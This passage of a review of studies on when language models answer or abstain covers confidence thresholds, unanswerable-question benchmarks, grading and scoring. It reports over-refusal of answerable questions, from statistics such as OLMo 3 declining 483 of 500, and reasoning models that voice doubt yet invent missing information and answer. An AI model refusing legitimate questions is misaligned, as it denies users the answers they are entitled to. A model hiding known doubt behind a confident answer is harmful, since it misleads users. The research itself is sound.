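With the "I abstain" line, the models made fewer reversals, on 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions, partly because Moon tested three thresholds instead of five. Their decisions were consistent mainly because they declined almost everything. At a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, but it answered 32% of those 483 correctly when told never to abstain. If declining a question it could answer correctly counts as a false refusal, OLMo 3 made about 155 of them.

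#### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the rule because it can't estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed the model its own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 0.7, the model should have answered at a threshold of 0.5 and abstained at 0.9.

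Moon scored the response on a scale where 1 means the model switches exactly as the rule requires and 0 means it ignores the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that switched at the right thresholds but very gradually could score 0.05, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model ignored the rule. But these models also switched at the wrong points. When the threshold rose by 0.4, the stated probability at which they became more likely to answer than abstain rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, and it fell in Tulu 3.

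The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained no real question and answer, so the models could apply the rule somewhat better as an abstract problem than to their own answers. Some models also weighed the supplied probability against their own assessment of the answer. Tulu 3 gave the two roughly equal weight, so its result doesn't cleanly separate poor estimates from a failure to apply the threshold.

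### Applying the threshold outside the model

A tester can take the decision away from the model. Moon did this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with an instruction never to abstain.
2. A new conversation shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct. The software records the probability that the model assigns to "True".
3. The software converts this into a realistic chance of being right, using questions whose answers the tester knows. If answers that score 0.95 turn out to be right 60% of the time, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.6.
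4. The system gives the answer only if that chance is above the threshold.

This method passes the monotonicity test automatically because raising the threshold can't increase its coverage. The table compares it with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The gain is how far the score exceeds that of always abstaining, when a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t.

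| Threshold | Method | Questions answered | Answers that were right | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

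With the "I abstain" line, the models chose well which questions to answer. More than 80% of those answers were right, compared with 47% when the models had to answer every question. Moon then compared the two methods on equal numbers of questions, picking those with the highest probability of "True", and found no clear difference in accuracy. The line's main fault at a threshold of 0.5 was therefore that the models refused far too many questions.

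Under the original rubric, a model could look cautious from its abstention rate alone and still be much worse at choosing which questions to decline. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, OLMo 3 declined 88% at a threshold of 0.75, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. It had answered about 6% of the questions correctly when the prompt stated no rule.

The external threshold has its own weakness, because the conversion in step 3 depends on the questions used to set it. When Moon set the conversion with TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored below constant abstention. Setting it with PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the system cautious instead, though at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the "I abstain" line. Skipping the conversion also led to scores below constant abstention. A developer would therefore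 need questions with known answers that resemble what users ask.

#### Can training teach the rule?

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to follow the threshold, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9, but the model learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt. After training, it answered 31% of the questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 92% when the prompt began with a request to keep the reply to a few words.

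Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of the questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never reversed a decision. Asking for a short reply still brought the share it answered back to 93%. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, the original training scored higher at 0.75 than always abstaining would, so the failure on OLMo 3 may not apply to other models. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high.

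### Why do the studies disagree?

The frontier models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, while Moon's small models barely changed how often they did. Other studies complicate the obvious explanation, which is model size.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models their RiskEval test, which lets a model answer or abstain and penalizes each error by up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. But the models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K alike. Their stated confidence also changed little, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made no real difference.

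The ten models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, all much more capable than the models in Moon's main experiments. Two of the ten reason at length before answering. So neither size nor reasoning guarantees that a model will respond to a stated penalty.

Wang and colleagues then applied the scoring rule themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost 0 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

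The improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. None of the ten models scored above 0 even with the rule applied, so abstaining on every question would have beaten them all. Randomly replacing some answers with abstentions would also have raised their negative scores. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, about 84 percentage points above its accuracy. At 91% confidence, answering is the right choice whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 10, so the model's failure to abstain at those penalties follows from its false confidence. Its decisions conflicted with its stated confidence only at higher penalties.

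Moon summarises three more studies, which mostly found partial responses:

- Wu and colleagues (2025) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but not as much as the best policy required. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.
- Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose but didn't follow it accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, which would be right only if nearly half the questions were almost hopeless for it.
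- I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

The I-CALM result seems to conflict with Moon's, because the threshold in the rubric is a reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining is rewarded at all, and much less to the size of the reward. That would also fit the large effect of simply naming the "don't know" reply.

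Several differences could explain why frontier models respond more than small ones. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model followed the threshold more closely when the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on that test and Qwen3-8B scored 0.15. Yet raising the threshold barely changed how often Qwen3-14B declined its own questions, so understanding the rule wasn't enough.

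Reasoning may also help. Wu and colleagues got better decisions by breaking the task into steps, and the four models in the *Nature* study reason before they answer, whereas Moon's main models had to reply within 256 tokens. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and on 38 at 0.9, but that difference could easily be chance.

The wording of the rule probably matters too. In RiskEval, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate hardly changed with the size of the penalty, but in the work by Kalai and colleagues, the same model almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when instructed to guess. A model may follow a direct instruction about abstaining more readily than it infers from a points penalty when to abstain. The two tests also used different questions, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording. A fair test of the effect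 of model size would give small and frontier models the same questions, prompts and grader, and none of these studies did that on a large scale.

### Users rarely state a threshold

Someone who asks an assistant for Kalai's birthday doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong date. Results from tests with a stated scoring rule may therefore reveal little about everyday use, where the model has to judge how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real prompts. The right confidence threshold for answering also varies from case to case. In their example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

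They come closest to a reply when they compare models with students, who guess more in exams than in ordinary life because they know when they are taking an exam and how it will be marked. Models can't tell when guessing is rewarded if benchmarks reward it without a stated rule. Developers who want high scores then have a reason to build models that guess everywhere. If the rule is stated, a model can guess in the exam and remain cautious elsewhere. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini when the prompt stated no rule, but more accurate when both were told to guess, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It could do this without giving up its usual caution.

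This is a good argument for stating the rule in benchmarks, because doing so removes a reason to avoid cautious models. But a model that abstains correctly at a stated threshold might not choose a sensible threshold by itself. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with an unstated rule could measure this ability if their scores reflected the harm of each error, but they note that such harms are hard to assess.

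A company could instead put a threshold in its assistant's standing instructions, so that users wouldn't have to mention one. The benefit would depend on how well the model followed the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, even the four frontier models would have scored better by refusing every question.

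## What do tests with unanswerable questions find?

Most of the tests described so far use questions that have answers. Refusals are easier to judge when a question has no answer, because declining is then right for every model. But many questions that look unanswerable do have answers, and others are so odd that a model could recognize them as unanswerable without any knowledge of the subject.

### How to write a question with no answer

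| Method | Example | What could make it answerable | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a thing | A request to describe the animal "Penapis lusitanica" | Something real has that name | The name sounds made up |
| Assume something false | "Why did Einstein turn down his Nobel Prize?" | The assumption is true on some reading | The assumption is outlandish |
| Delete information | "How much did she pay in total?", without the prices | The model remembers the original | The question starts abruptly |
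| Add a contradiction | A report gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million | One figure is clearly more reliable | The two figures stand side by side |
| Ask about the future | "Who will win the 2040 election?" | The event happens, or someone has already settled it | The date |
| Leave out a detail | How much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight | A formula covers every case | The missing detail is obvious |

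Invented names can have both problems. For *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues made names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real names, then checked that the results weren't in a database. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to generate names and checked them with a web search. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the swapped names as real, but 18.7% of the names from language models. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rates were 11.5% and 2.3%.

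Style probably explains some of this. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognise their own inventions as fake, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them. This may not have removed every clue. The subjects also differ, and an obscure plant is easier to believe in than an unknown scientific discovery. Some of the swapped names might be real, since the database of living things holds about 145,000 records and biologists have named far more species.

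A false premise has to be false on every reasonable reading. Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel, so a slightly different question about this would be answerable.

*AbstentionBench* makes some of its unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K and two other exams. These exams are public, so a model that saw a distinctive problem in training might fill in the missing numbers from memory. The benchmark also treats a question about current events as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the models' training cutoff. That label doesn't hold for a model trained later or one that can search the web. Some questions about the future already have answers, such as which city will host the 2032 Summer Olympics (Brisbane).

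The question about the dog comes from *AbstentionBench*. A helpful reply would explain how to work out the dose and ask for the dog's weight. The benchmark would count this as abstaining, but a stricter grader might count it as an answer.

Ambiguity is perhaps the hardest flaw to create. Muhamed and colleagues illustrate it with a question about when "the company" took control of India. The passage says that the East India Company gained a foothold there in 1611 and that the Dutch East India Company also set up posts. The model should refuse because "the company" could be either one, but a reader who knows some history will assume the question means the British company. Even the original question didn't quite match the passage, because gaining a foothold in a country isn't the same as taking control of it.

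### Real facts and invented names

*HalluLens* measures refusals of real facts and answers about invented things separately. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on three main tasks:

- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions. A language model writes a new set from Wikipedia pages for each test, so developers can't train on the questions in advance.
- LongWiki has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph to answer.
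- NonExistentRefusal asks about the invented names.

Bang and colleagues assume that the models have read Wikipedia, so they count every refusal on PreciseWikiQA as false. Their hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not refuse. The table adds the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of all questions | Correct, of all questions | Accepted an invented name |
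|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 51.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 17.9% | 30.1% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9% | 78.1% | 65.6% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 17.3% | 86.4% |
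| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 42.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same hallucination rate, but the larger model gave about five times as many wrong answers because it answered far more questions. Someone choosing between them would also need the refusal rate.

The trade-off is clearest in the two 70B Llama models. The later version answered more of the questions, an increase of 32 percentage points. About 10 points of that increase were correct answers and 22 were wrong ones. The later version also accepted many more invented names as real.

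The trade-off differs between models, though. Claude 3 Haiku refused nearly two-thirds of the questions about real facts but still accepted 39.8% of the invented names, only slightly fewer than GPT-4o, which almost never refused a real question. Qwen2.5-14B refused fewer real questions than Claude 3 Haiku and also accepted fewer invented names. So a model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at noticing that something doesn't exist.

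Calling every refusal on PreciseWikiQA false is also unfair to small models, which may not retain every Wikipedia page in their training data. Mistral-7B answered nearly everything and got 17.3% of the questions right. If Llama-3.1-8B could answer about the same share correctly, forcing it to answer every question would have added roughly 9 percentage points of correct answers and 74 of wrong ones. Most of its refusals would then be justified, in the sense that its answers would have been wrong.

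Models refused much less often on LongWiki, where the rate fell to 22.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, partly because Bang and colleagues left out the more obscure half of the pages. But Wikipedia supported only 45% of the claims in Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 71% of those in GPT-4o's, according to an automatic check that agreed with people about 77% of the time.

### Does training in reasoning make models answer too readily?

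*AbstentionBench*, from Meta, covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, over 35,000 in all. It reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstaining is sometimes the right response, and added its own altered exam questions, for a total of 20 datasets. It sorts the questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent.

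The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Performance depended heavily on the dataset. Models abstained almost perfectly on a set of well-known unknowns, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions that lack key details about the patient. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had similar average results.

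The most surprising finding concerned reasoning models. *AbstentionBench* compared two of them with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, built from Llama-3.3-70B
- s1.1-32B, built from Qwen2.5-32B

Reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% on questions that models should have declined to answer. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most. When a problem was missing information, the reasoning models often made it up and then solved the problem.

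Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems. But it abstained about as often as before on the altered GSM8K problems, and less often on another set of mathematics problems.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still not abstain. On this evidence, at least some of these failures happen after the model has noticed that the question may be unanswerable.

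*AbstentionBench* suggests that rewarding correct final answers during training worsens abstention. It tested this on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, in which the model learns from example replies and then from people's preferences between replies. It got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that software can check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

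That pattern fits the argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and varying the reasoning effort of o1 gave mixed results. Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning changed how well it refused by less than one percentage point. Their experiment varied only how long an already trained model could reason, so it doesn't contradict the finding about training.

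These results don't show how today's reasoning models behave, because all the models tested are at least a year old. Eltahir and colleagues found that some models from 2026 still make the related mistake of choosing a wrong option when the right one is missing.

### Refusing for the wrong reason

Muhamed and colleagues made unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. They started with 200 questions that leading models could answer, half with a single passage each and half with ten. They then wrote 176 instructions for altering a question or its passages, covering six kinds of flaw at three strengths. The weakest alterations leave the question answerable, to test whether a model refuses too readily. A model should refuse when the alteration is medium or strong.

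Four language models made the alterations, and a question entered the test only if all four approved it. An expert then checked 180 questions from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage ones and 88.3% of the multi-passage ones.

The prompt lists a refusal code for each kind of flaw and tells the model to reply with the right code if it can't answer. This gives six possible outcomes. If a question is answerable, the model can answer it correctly, answer it wrongly or make a false refusal. If it isn't, there are three possibilities:

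- a correct refusal, which names the right flaw
- a wrong refusal, which names a different flaw
- a missed refusal, in which the model answers

The next table shows how models responded on average to the unanswerable single-passage questions.

| Flaw | Example | Correct refusal | Wrong refusal | Missed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the chief executive | 88.1% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
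| Contradiction | The text gives two revenue figures | 82.7% | 5.0% | 12.3% |
| False premise | The question concerns a division that doesn't exist | 53.2% | 42.4% | 4.3% |
| Request for an opinion | Which of two paintings is more beautiful? | 49.5% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguity | "The bat" could be an animal or sports gear | 31.4% | 18.4% | 50.1% |
| Wrong level of detail | An average salary, when the text gives only two people's pay | 7.6% | 86.8% | 5.7% |

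Models answered half of the ambiguous questions, far more than any other kind. This may not always be a mistake, since a reader can easily settle on one meaning in the example about India. The expert also rejected more ambiguous questions than any other kind, although only about 12% of those in the single-passage set.

Refusals with the wrong code are less worrying than they look. When a text lacked the right level of detail, models usually said that information was missing, which is a fair description of a text that gives only two of a company's fifty salaries. Muhamed and colleagues explain the difference between these two codes in the prompt and rank the codes for cases where several apply, so a model that follows the instructions closely should choose the intended code. But the score then partly measures how well a model applies their categories.

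A refusal that gives the wrong reason can still mislead a user. Someone who is told that information is missing may search for another document when the problem is in the question.

This affects how to read the study's main result, that no model reached 50% "refusal accuracy" on the multi-passage set. The measure counts a refusal only if the model gives the right reason for it. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 47.4%, but refused 70.3% of the unanswerable questions.

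### Too many refusals or too few?

The study tested over 30 models and model versions released up to mid-2025. They made very different kinds of mistakes, as the results for five of them show. False refusals are given as a share of the answerable questions, and missed refusals as a share of the unanswerable ones.

| Model | False refusals, single passage | Missed refusals, single passage | False refusals, multi-passage | Missed refusals, multi-passage |
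|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 47.9% |

GPT-4o refused 88.4% of all the single-passage questions and 95.7% of the unanswerable ones. Muhamed and colleagues at one point mistakenly give the first figure as its refusal rate on unanswerable questions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Nova Premier had the opposite problem on the multi-passage set, where they answered about half of the unanswerable questions. The researchers put this share at over a third, but the figures behind their claim, 32.9% and 37.6%, are shares of all the two models' replies.

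The number of passages made a large difference to some models. Claude 4 Sonnet failed to refuse 10.9% of the questions it should have refused when given one passage, and 47.0% when given ten. With ten passages, a model has more text in which it can overlook a flaw or find material to piece together an answer. The one-passage and ten-passage sets also contain different questions and different proportions of each flaw, so the number of passages may not explain the whole difference.

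GPT-4o's false refusal rate in this test shows that slight flaws in a question easily lead it to refuse. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would refuse most of what people ask, and in *HalluLens* it refused only 4.1% of ordinary factual questions. The answerable questions here all contain such a flaw, and the prompt describes six reasons to refuse. GPT-4o had answered the original single-passage questions correctly, so the alterations must have triggered most of these refusals.

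Training can improve refusal accuracy, but there is little evidence that it does so reliably. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, with and without training on preferences between replies. This training raised refusal accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across four model sizes, but most of the gain came from the 7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model got worse.

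### How the mix of questions changes the result

About 70% of the questions in the multi-passage set are unanswerable, probably a much larger share than most assistants are given in ordinary use. This share doesn't directly affect the false and missed refusal rates, because each rate covers only one kind of question. But it can change which mistake is more common overall.

Suppose a share u of N questions is unanswerable, and a model has a false refusal rate f and a missed refusal rate m. Then:

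false refusals = N × (1 − u) × f

missed refusals = N × u × m

The table applies Claude 4 Sonnet's multi-passage rates, 26.4% and 47.0%, to 1,000 questions.

| Unanswerable questions | False refusals | Missed refusals | All refusals | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79 | 329 | 450 | 82% |
| 36% | 169 | 169 | 360 | 53% |
| 5% | 251 | 24 | 277 | 10% |

The model behaves the same way on each kind of question in every row, but how cautious it looks varies. In the first row, it looks reckless because it answers 329 questions it should have refused and refuses only 79 it should have answered. In the last row, it looks far too cautious, with more than ten false refusals for every missed refusal.

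Overall rates such as GPT-4o's 88.4% also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. According to the published counts, 536 of the 1,600 single-passage questions are answerable, which would give GPT-4o an overall refusal rate of about 85%. The reported 88.4% fits its other two rates only if about 22% of the questions were answerable, so the separate rates are safer to use.

Even the separate rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The 26.4% false refusal rate in the example comes from questions with slight flaws, and a model would probably refuse plain questions much less often. If it refused only 2% of them, the last row would have 19 false refusals instead of 251, and missed refusals would again be the more common mistake. Moon's small models also abstained far more often when the prompt named an abstention reply, so a prompt that lists several refusal codes may well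 produce more refusals than an ordinary conversation.

Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial flaws may not match the messier faults in real documents. They also give the model its passages, whereas a working assistant has to search for them, and a poor search can make an answerable question unanswerable. To find out which mistake users will meet more often, a developer could label a sample of real queries and the passages the search returned, then measure both rates.

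## How are replies labelled and turned into a score?

Each reply needs a label before anyone can count refusals or wrong answers, and graders don't always agree on the label. Suppose a user asks for Einstein's birthday and the model writes, "I don't know, but it could be 14 March 1879." One grader may label this a refusal and another a correct answer.

### Three ways to label a reply

The cheapest method is phrase matching, in which software searches a reply for fixed wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains an abstention phrase, and compares other replies with a list of accepted names for the answer. Phrase matching gives the same result every time, but it misses any wording that isn't on its lists.

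A model grader is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer, the reply and a written definition of each label. It can recognise a correct answer in unexpected words. To check the grader for SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 replies by hand, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader's label on two. They note that this was not a formal study.

Another of their checks shows how a few grading mistakes can matter. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, the grader marked 56 answers wrong, 15 of them mistakenly. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the reported errors, because the trainer made so few real ones. The same could happen with a very accurate model. If a model answers 5% of questions wrongly and the grader wrongly rejects another 1.5%, the reported error rate is 6.5%, almost a third too high.

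Human labels are slow to produce, so researchers mostly use them on a sample, to check the other two methods.

### Hedged and partial replies

Graders disagree most about replies that contain both a refusal and an answer, or only part of an answer. SimpleQA has three labels for these cases. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth for partial answers. This benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. The table applies each set of rules to four replies about Einstein's birthday.

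| Reply | Phrase matching | SimpleQA (2024) | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know, but it could be 14 March 1879" | Abstention | Correct | Not attempted |
| "I don't know, but it could be 15 March 1879" | Abstention | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "March 1879" | Wrong | Not attempted | Probably partial |
| "He was a physicist from Germany" | Wrong | Not attempted | Unclear |

SimpleQA's label for a hedged guess depends on whether the guess is right, whereas AA-Omniscience ignores the guess if the model says it doesn't know. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, the question is which philosopher proposed a famous thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it isn't aware of the answer but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply is graded "not attempted". A model that put "I don't know" before every guess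 would therefore have no wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, but no correct ones either.

Partial answers are hard to grade consistently, even with detailed instructions. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, because it is right to the last significant figure. But "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than necessary. Version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference is 1.5.0, and this true but incomplete answer counts towards the model's hallucination rate.

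### How often do graders match human labels?

Moon tested two model graders and phrase matching against reference labels for 240 randomly chosen replies. Moon assigned these labels without knowing which model had written each reply or how the graders had marked it. A Claude model separately labelled the same replies as a second rater, and Moon then settled the final labels.

| Grader | Agreement with the final labels |
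|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the study's main grader | 97.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% |
| Phrase matching | 83.8% |

The two model graders differ by only four replies, which could easily be chance, but phrase matching agreed with the labels on 32 fewer replies than the main grader. Moon also labelled 60 replies on which the main grader and phrase matching had disagreed. These labels matched the main grader on 86.7% of the replies and phrase matching on 10.0%. All 240 random replies came from prompts that let models abstain in any words. Phrase matching would probably do better if the prompt told models to write "I abstain".

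The methods differ mainly because many abstentions are never declared. The main grader used SimpleQA's definition of "not attempted", which can include a vague remark with no admission of ignorance. Of the replies to prompts without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% were abstentions declared in the first sentence and another 7.7% were undeclared abstentions. In three of the four main model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared.

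The most extreme case was RL-Zero General, an open reasoning model. The main grader counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, and phrase matching counted 1%. Both figures may be correct, because phrase matching counts explicit admissions of ignorance, whereas the grader counts replies that give no checkable answer. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance needs the phrase-matching figure, while someone who wants to know how many questions go unanswered needs the grader's.

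The choice of method also affects scores and conclusions. For OLMo 3 7B, with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the difference in how the two methods identify abstentions changed the score by 0.27 points per question. Two of the study's planned statistical tests gave different results when phrase matching replaced the main grader. Moon recommends that researchers state how they identified abstentions and repeat important comparisons with a second method checked against human labels.

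A benchmark's grader can also change between editions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the AA-Omniscience grader in August. Most models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, changed by less than a point. The same update changed three other tests, so we can't tell from the index how much the AA-Omniscience results changed.

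### Eight scores from three counts

Once every reply has a label, a tester can count the labels and turn the counts into a score. Suppose that for every 100 questions, a model answers c correctly and w wrongly, and refuses r, with no partial answers. The table defines eight scores and applies them to three imaginary models. Model A never refuses, B refuses 40 questions, and C refuses 78.

| Score | Formula | A: 50 right, 50 wrong, 0 refused | B: 45 right, 15 wrong, 40 refused | C: 20 right, 2 wrong, 78 refused |
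|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / 100 | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| Accuracy among attempts | c / (c + w) | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | w / 100 | 50% | 15% | 2% |
| Wrong answers, of attempts | w / (c + w) | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | w / (w + r) | 100% | 27% | 2.5% |
| F-score | 2c / (200 − r) | 50% | 56% | 33% |
| Net score | c − w | 0 | 30 | 18 |
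| Score with a penalty of 9 | c − 9w | −400 | −90 | 2 |

A has the best accuracy, B has the best net score, and C comes first when an error costs 9 points. A leads only while the penalty for an error is below one-seventh of a point. B then leads until the penalty reaches about 1.9, and C leads above that. But at a penalty of 9, C scores only 2 points per 100 questions, barely more than the 0 it would get by refusing them all.

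Researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for all three shares of wrong answers in the table. OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, *HalluLens* divides it by the number of attempts, and Artificial Analysis divides it by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. B's hallucination rate is 15%, 25% or 27%, respectively. The difference is larger for A, whose rate is 50% by the first two definitions and 100% by the third.

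Giving 0.9 points for a refusal instead of deducting 9 for an error creates the same incentive and ranks the models in the same order, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores to a tenth of the size. With the credit, A averages 0.50 points per question, B 0.81 and C 0.902, and a model that refuses everything gets 0.90. B therefore looks close to C with the credit but far behind with the deduction.

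Pan and colleagues list another variant that deducts a fixed amount for every attempt, right or wrong. With their deduction of 0.2, answering raises the expected score whenever the model's chance of being right is above 20%. A penalty of a quarter of a point for each error gives the same threshold.

### What the F-score rewards

Wei and colleagues proposed the F-score as a single figure for SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so it is low if either share is low. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts but only 19% of all questions scores about the same, even though it gives wrong answers to about 5% of the questions, compared with 70% for the first model.

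Wei and colleagues also point out a loophole in the F-score. It can pay a model to guess even when it is only 50% sure. The formula in the table shows that the real cutoff is often lower. If a model attempts one more question with a probability p of being right, its expected F-score rises whenever

p > F/2

where F is its current score as a fraction. B has an F-score of about 0.56, so it gains from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. For a model with an F-score of 0.1 the cutoff is only 5%. The weakest models therefore have the most to gain from guessing.

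Published results show how little the F-score penalizes errors. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 35.0%, although GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 36.1%. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 15 points ahead.

Wei and colleagues suggest a stated penalty as a score without the loophole, although whoever sets the penalty has to choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

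### Two OpenAI models, scored eight ways

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini shows how the choice of score affects a real result. Kalai and colleagues published the counts, which are enough to calculate the other scores.

| Score on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / refused | 22% / 26% / 52% | 24% / 75% / 1% |
| Accuracy among attempts | 46% | 24% |
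| Wrong answers, of attempts | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini does better only on accuracy. The size of gpt-5-thinking-mini's advantage on errors depends on how hallucination rate is defined. Its error rate was about a third of o4-mini's as a share of all questions, or of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, but only 28% lower as a share of attempts. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were wrong, which isn't obvious from the 26% figure that OpenAI chose.

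### How can 57% accuracy go with an 86% hallucination rate?

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without web search or other tools. A software agent built on GPT-5 wrote the original version's 6,000 questions, on 42 topics, from authoritative sources. The prompt tells models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest on the test at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures would be impossible if they were shares of the same questions, because they add up to 143%. Jackson and colleagues define the rate as

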